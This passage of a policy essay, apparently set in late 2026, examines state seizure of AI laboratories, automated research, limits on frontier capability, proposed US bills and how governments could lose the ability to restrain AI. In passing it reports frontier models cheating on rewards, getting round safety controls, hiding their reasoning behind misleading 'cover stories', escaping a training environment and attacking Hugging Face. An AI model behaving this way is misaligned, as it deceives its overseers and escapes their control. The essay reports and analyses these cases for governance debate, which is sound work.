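5. **Customers leave.** The company loses income and the user data that helped it improve its models.

A seized company could fall behind the frontier within months. If coercion halved the pace of its research while rivals carried on as before, the laboratory would be three months behind after six months, about as far as the best open-weight model trailed the best proprietary one in early December. The government would then own a model not much better than one anybody could download. A laboratory that started with a long lead would stay at the frontier longer, as would one whose rivals the government had also slowed. But slowing them all this much for a year would use up most of the seven-month American lead over China that jhallard estimated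 in early 2026.

Events since then count against the funding step. Three months after the ban on Claude, investors put another $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion. The listing was the largest ever, even though it came after the June order and the government's victory in the appeals court. Investors plainly did not think a seizure was imminent. But this evidence covers only the milder forms of pressure, since the government never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude and never appointed anyone to its board. With about $250 billion in cash, Anthropic could also have survived a long break in fundraising.

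The prediction about staff is more convincing, because most of the ownership plans would add a financial reason to leave. Sanders's tax would roughly halve the value of employees' shares, whether the company issued new shares to the government or shareholders gave up some of theirs. Under the plan for civil-service pay, a top researcher might earn far less. Schneier and Sanders can accept that more easily than most, because they want useful public AI and reject the race to build AGI. But their laboratory would not suit a government that wants to control a superintelligence, because the best researchers would probably work elsewhere.

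Staff might behave differently if they thought the government was right, as the Manhattan Project's scientists mostly did. Some researchers might welcome a government seizure if they had just watched their own model try to escape. jhallard's sequence describes an unwilling company in something like peacetime, which was the situation in February 2026.

A government can also leave the unwilling company alone and build up a more obedient one. It could send that company the next delivery of chips, lend it money, speed up visas for its foreign researchers, or even give it a rival's weights and data. New chips are useful almost immediately, but a method designed for one model may not work on another, and the people who know how to adapt it would still be at the rival. Officials would also find it easier to judge which company obeys them than which will have the best model in six months, so they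 might end up with a laboratory that is better at passing audits than at developing models.

### Running a laboratory without its staff

The case against seizure is weaker if AI can do the research. A government that seized the weights and computers would then get most of the workforce too, since the AI researchers would be copies of the model. They could not resign or join a competitor. jhallard accepts this point. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers fails under pressure, while one run by 15 executives and a lot of software looks more like an ordinary defence contractor. The best strategy for a government might therefore be to wait until AI can do the research.

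Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude also wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to an October securities filing. That figure is weaker evidence that the staff are replaceable, because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results. Mowshowitz concluded from the share prospectus that the company's core plan is to "close the loop", which means recursive self-improvement.

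A rough calculation shows how much automation a government would need. Let *a* be the share of research that AI can do without people, and *s* the share of the staff who stay. If AI work continues at its old speed and everything else slows in proportion to the missing staff, the laboratory's new pace, compared with its old one, is:

1 ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*)/*s*)

| Research AI can do alone | Pace if half the staff leave | Pace if nine in ten leave |
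|---|---|---|
| 26 per cent | 57 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 80 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 92 per cent |

The first row understates the damage from a seizure, because Claude's 26 per cent still needed supervision and the best researchers would probably be among the first to leave. A hostile takeover in late 2026 would therefore still have badly damaged Anthropic's research. At 95 per cent automation, a government could lose half the staff with little effect on the research. Nobody knows when a laboratory will reach that point, and the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate. But a laboratory close to building a superintelligence would probably be well down the table, so staff may be least able to spoil a seizure when a government most wants to attempt one.

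Automated research also makes know-how easier to seize. A human researcher can keep a useful trick in their head, but an AI system's instructions, code and experimental results usually end up in files. Whoever takes the files gets a record of how the work was done, including the failures.

The model might still refuse to cooperate. In jhallard's story, Claude turns down military tasks even after the contract allows them. A government that relied on Claude for its research would have to ask Claude to help remove those refusals. If Claude declined, officials would again need human experts, and they would need even better ones if it only pretended to help.

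A laboratory that could run without its staff would also have lost most of the people who could refuse or report an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues made the same point about soldiers and officials when writing about AI-enabled coups. Training a model to pick out government critics from their private messages would today take a team of engineers, any of whom could resign, warn a judge or call a journalist. With automated research, one official and a few obedient managers might be enough. Staff already resign and speak out against their own companies. Ackerman describes how Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

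Losing the check that staff provide is a reason to create other checks while staff still have some bargaining power, but it does not favour private ownership, since private owners of an automated laboratory would escape that check too. For example, a law could require the laboratory to keep tamper-proof records of every instruction given to its AI researchers and let inspectors from a court or legislature read them. Inspectors would be a weaker check than engineers in one respect, because they would usually find out about an instruction only after it had been carried out.

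### China's reasons for leaving its developers private

China has more power than the United States to nationalise its AI companies, but it had not used that power by the summer of 2026. American supporters of a takeover sometimes assume that it could do so overnight. The Chinese government has less need to own developers because it already has many ways to influence them, an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". Developers have to register their models, and officials can review their security, direct state companies to work with them and decide who gets access to publicly funded computers. The Communist Party also has its own channels into private companies.

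The Chinese state also has reasons not to nationalise its AI laboratories. Chinese AI depends on young researchers, competition between cities and companies, and engineers returning from abroad. A nationalised laboratory could lose its best people and fall behind, even with priority access to the state's computers. Official policy reflects this worry, with measures to attract talent and reform pay, and a 2025 law that reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy. Meanwhile, the state supports AI development from outside the laboratories. It pushes its own companies to invest in computing power, and its latest five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services and the testing of models.

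This supports jhallard's argument, since a government with few legal obstacles to seizing a company has judged that doing so would do more harm than good. The support is limited, though, because Chinese developers are still some way behind the American leaders, so Beijing has not yet had to decide what to do about a private company with the most powerful AI in the world.

The Cairo Review predicts harsher measures if a developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a major security or political incident, or if a war over Taiwan threatened the supply of chips. Proof that an American laboratory had crossed a dangerous threshold could have the same effect. Even then, Beijing would probably start with stricter licences, guaranteed government access and direct instructions to managers. Taken too far, these controls could damage the companies as surely as a takeover would,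 though more slowly.

Each government may also misread the other. Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the company's engineers working inside the National Security Agency, as proof that American laboratories already serve the state. Many Americans believe the same about Chinese laboratories, although The Cairo Review found no evidence that they were deeply involved in military work. If the United States seized a company to match China, it could therefore give Beijing a reason to take control of laboratories that it had not already seized.

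The Chinese government also holds back from seizing AI companies because it needs their researchers. If AI takes over most of the researchers' work, both the Chinese and American governments will have less to lose from a seizure.

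## Developers keeping their strongest systems, autumn 2026

Developers still controlled the strongest AI models in early December 2026, despite the orders to Anthropic and the plans for public ownership. They decided which models to train, which to sell and which to keep for their own research. The government had delayed some releases and cut off some users, but training stopped that autumn only when a company chose to stop it.

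### Models that stay inside the company

By November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their best models, according to the more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills. In internal tests, staff had found these models difficult or impossible to contain.

Reinforcement learning is part of the problem because more capable models get better at earning their rewards by cheating, which can include getting round safety controls. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. If so, a company deciding whether a model is safe would be relying partly on evidence that the model itself produces and can distort.

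Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also support for a middle course, in which companies would keep frontier models to themselves and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics.

Keeping a model internal stops outsiders from misusing it directly, but gives less protection against the model's behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models during OpenAI's tests. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it is responsible for how it trains and uses its models as well as for releasing them.

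Internal use also has risks. Developers use their best models to help build the next ones, so a hidden flaw could spread to later models. Outsiders lose the chance to find faults, as Amazon reportedly did with Fable 5. A few executives would also have abilities that nobody else had, which is one route to an AI-enabled coup.

Mills's sources were anonymous, so it's hard to know how common their views are. But some senior staff have said similar things under their own names. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought no laboratory had solved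 alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future* for OpenAI. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They also wrote that every frontier developer should make the same commitment.

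They proposed two principles. Developers should agree on "evolving limits" to how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers should also have to show that they have enough safeguards in place before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

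OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives the correct next tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, the same as a uniform choice among eight tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

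*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a vast amount of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression. A computer using a model with a perplexity of 8 needs an average of 3 bits to store each token, because 2³ = 8. Pachocki therefore thinks the pace at which compressors improve is key to understanding progress in AI as a whole. He published OpenAI's scores even though they show competitors where the company stands.

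A limit on computing power gradually becomes too loose, because developers find more efficient training methods and can then build better models with the same number of chips. A limit on perplexity would take those improvements into account. Two employees of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, though one was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for a limit.

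Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls perplexity a useful measure but says it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Nearly all the progress between the two came from later training, especially in reasoning. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

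Comparing the perplexity of different companies' models is also difficult, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 3,000 bits to store the same article. One divides it into 1,000 tokens, at 3 bits each, and has a perplexity of 8. The other divides it into 1,200 tokens, at 2.5 bits each, and has a perplexity of about 5.7. The second model looks better because its perplexity is lower, even though both predict the article equally well. Measuring bits per character would solve this, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

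Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the more basic problem that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. A regulator who can't tell whether a model with a perplexity of 5 will be better at writing poetry or at making bioweapons has no obvious place to set a limit.

OpenAI has not proposed one either. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. In a commentary on their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) concluded that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That fairly describes the current text, because a movable limit with no starting point does not rule out any model. The second principle could still make a difference if somebody other than the developer judged the safeguards. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had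 a similar weakness, since it let the company decide when its promise applied.

OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, without waiting for its rivals to do the same, after an agent escaped from a training environment. It said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Delays at Anthropic

On the same day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

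Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's CEO disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. This was a serious sacrifice, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

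Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. The wait adds about 15 per cent to the development time if a new generation takes three months to build, and would double it if automated research cut those three months to two weeks. Even if research and training became instantaneous, Anthropic could produce no more than 26 generations a year. That is still far too many for people to study each one properly, so the wait would need to be much longer if research became fast enough. Anthropic calls the rule experimental and could drop it at any time.

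### Whether people should hand decisions to AI

A developer could keep every legal right over a superintelligence and still let the system make the important decisions. In November the heads of AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone should give a system that power.

The argument followed a report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions told her that some employees there thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters often compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the evidence shows that the cars drive more safely than people do.

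Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. In a lecture at Harvard, he said it was a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). A published version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), states that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes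 the same resignation to this future in an employee of a large AI laboratory, who told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and that it was better than everyone dying.

Amodei rejected Mills's account, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. In his view, Mills had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talked about human control while building much the same products (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by Mills's report, and Anthropic added that it trains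 Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei's earlier remarks partly support both sides. In February he said that where lives or safety are at stake, people will really want to "turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he imagined AI systems distributing economic resources, perhaps according to human values. But he has said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

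His distinction between a task and government is clear for a single car but less clear when the tasks add up. Suppose a city lets AI systems schedule its hospitals, assign its police patrols, allocate public housing and draft its budget. Each is a task, and the council can cancel any of them. But after ten years the city may have no staff who know how to do the work, and the council may not understand the systems well enough to tell when they are wrong. Its members would still win elections but would decide very little. A useful test is therefore whether people could go back to making a decision themselves, which requires keeping some of the skill and staff to do so.

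Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He thinks it reasonable to infer that Amodei holds this belief, based on Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. That inference goes further than Amodei's remarks about life-critical cases, since someone can want AI to perform surgery without wanting it to rule humanity.

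Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any company has an alternative that is both stable and better. The only one he knows of is not building superintelligence. His objection applies to Altman and Wang as much as to Amodei. If rival companies each have a superintelligence, a company whose staff check every decision may lose to one whose staff do not. Shared limits on capability would reduce that pressure only if somebody enforced them.

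### Who could block a model

By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None of the main bills on frontier AI had become law by 4 December. Three of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, as described by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in how much the government would have to show:

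| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what showing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The new regulator | That the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards to judge it by |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | None at first, because the developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | The new regulator | That the model is dangerous, with help from government evaluators inside the company |
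| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | That the model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | That the system is superintelligent or has a listed "precursor" trait |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill to set uniform national rules and avoid what its sponsors called a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, neither the revised bill nor its two main competitors would override stronger state laws.

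Anthropic circulated its draft privately until Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported that the draft would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to block. In June a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, whereas the draft would require officials to go to a judge first.

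Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, since it has accused the government of punishing it for its views. But its draft sets a very high standard for blocking a model. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The MONITOR Act would let the regulator withhold approval until the developer produced better evidence, but under Anthropic's draft a judge might well decide that a 10 per cent chance is not an imminent risk, and the developer could release the model. A law could instead let the regulator block a model at once and require a court to review the decision within days.

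Amodei moved closer to the other bills in his November essay, writing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals still had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

A requirement to get approval before release does not by itself cover a model that a developer never releases. A company could train a system, use it to automate its research and never apply for approval. The SAFE AI Act would do more about this by putting evaluators inside the company and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they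 would apply from about July 2028.

The White House's SI Force, a group dealing with superintelligence, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The auditors may discover a dangerous internal model, but somebody else would need the power to stop the company from using it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid most of these problems by banning superintelligence. Their bill, introduced in September, would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It is hard to decide what counts as a precursor to superintelligence, and an article in *Reason* argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

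### How governments could lose the choice

These bills assume that a government can still restrain developers once it decides to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that this may stop being true, possibly without anyone noticing. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

He starts with a plan for an international halt. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would weaken the limit. Rival countries would inspect each other. Less dangerous models could keep running.

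The plan depends on training a model being much harder to hide than running one. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. If developers never train a dangerous model, inspectors can concentrate on large sites. Once such a model exists, they have to worry about every small cluster that could run a copy.

Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could undo each one:

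| Reversal | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 4 | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread too widely to track; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible | 5 | Training methods keep improving; a developer builds a dangerous model |

The last example applies even if the developer keeps the model secret. Deleting it would not restore the previous situation, because the developer could not prove to other countries that no copies remained. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could do enough AI research to produce a harmful successor. Such a model might look like a very good research assistant, which the developer would have strong reasons to build. By this standard, keeping the best models internal may eliminate the government's options as quickly as releasing them.

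Better training methods could also make the plan unworkable. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. If training a model takes 10,000 chips today, a single chip could train an equally capable model in the same time after about eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster rate. Inspectors could never find every chip in the world, so how long the plan could work depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the truth.

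Barnett recommends acting early because he thinks keeping the option open takes relatively little now. But the political obstacle is already large. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Barnett's answer is mutual inspection, which neither government has agreed to. His plan would also give governments detailed knowledge of who uses large numbers of chips and some control over what researchers may study. Anyone who fears government abuse of AI would want firm limits on those powers. But tracking chips does not require a government to own a laboratory or obtain its weights, so it is much less dangerous than a seizure.

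### Should developers keep control?

Developers know their models better than anyone else, and they can act faster than a legislature. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that Congress can take several years to pass a law, long enough for AI to go from a toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses". Anthropic could postpone a training run without a vote in Congress, but it could restart the run just as easily, so its speed helps the public only when the company wants to be careful.

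Developers' expertise has limits too. OpenAI's engineers took a week to realise that their own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Hubinger's comments suggest that even the best-informed people do not yet know how to align a superintelligence. Government officials would probably know even less, which is a good reason to leave the daily work to developers but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

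Private control also gives AI some independence from the state. Anthropic was able to refuse when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government laboratory would have found that much harder. But one company's refusal does not protect the public for long if its competitors agree, and xAI had already accepted the terms that Anthropic rejected.

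Amodei believes a careful company can improve safety practices at other companies. He asks recruits to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those employers almost always become more interested in that practice. This "Race to the Top" works best if the careful company is also in the lead, and he admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and companies that adopt safety practices to attract recruits may abandon them if they have to choose between safety and a decisive advantage.

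The objection about democracy is harder for developers to answer. Nobody elected them, and Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses them of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Altman and Brockman agree that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but until a public body has the power to refuse, their company will in practice decide. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals, but an agreement among the leading laboratories would leave most of the power with a few companies, even if they used it cautiously.

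Commercial pressure makes this worse. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, warned that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Anthropic's draft bill somewhat supports that suspicion, although the company's training delay shows that it will sometimes give up an advantage.

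Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge any of this. The public learned about the strongest internal models mainly through mathematical proofs, accidents and anonymous employees. OpenAI's perplexity scores were an improvement, but the company chose what to publish and when. Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check much more than a published score, if the company could not dismiss them for what they found.
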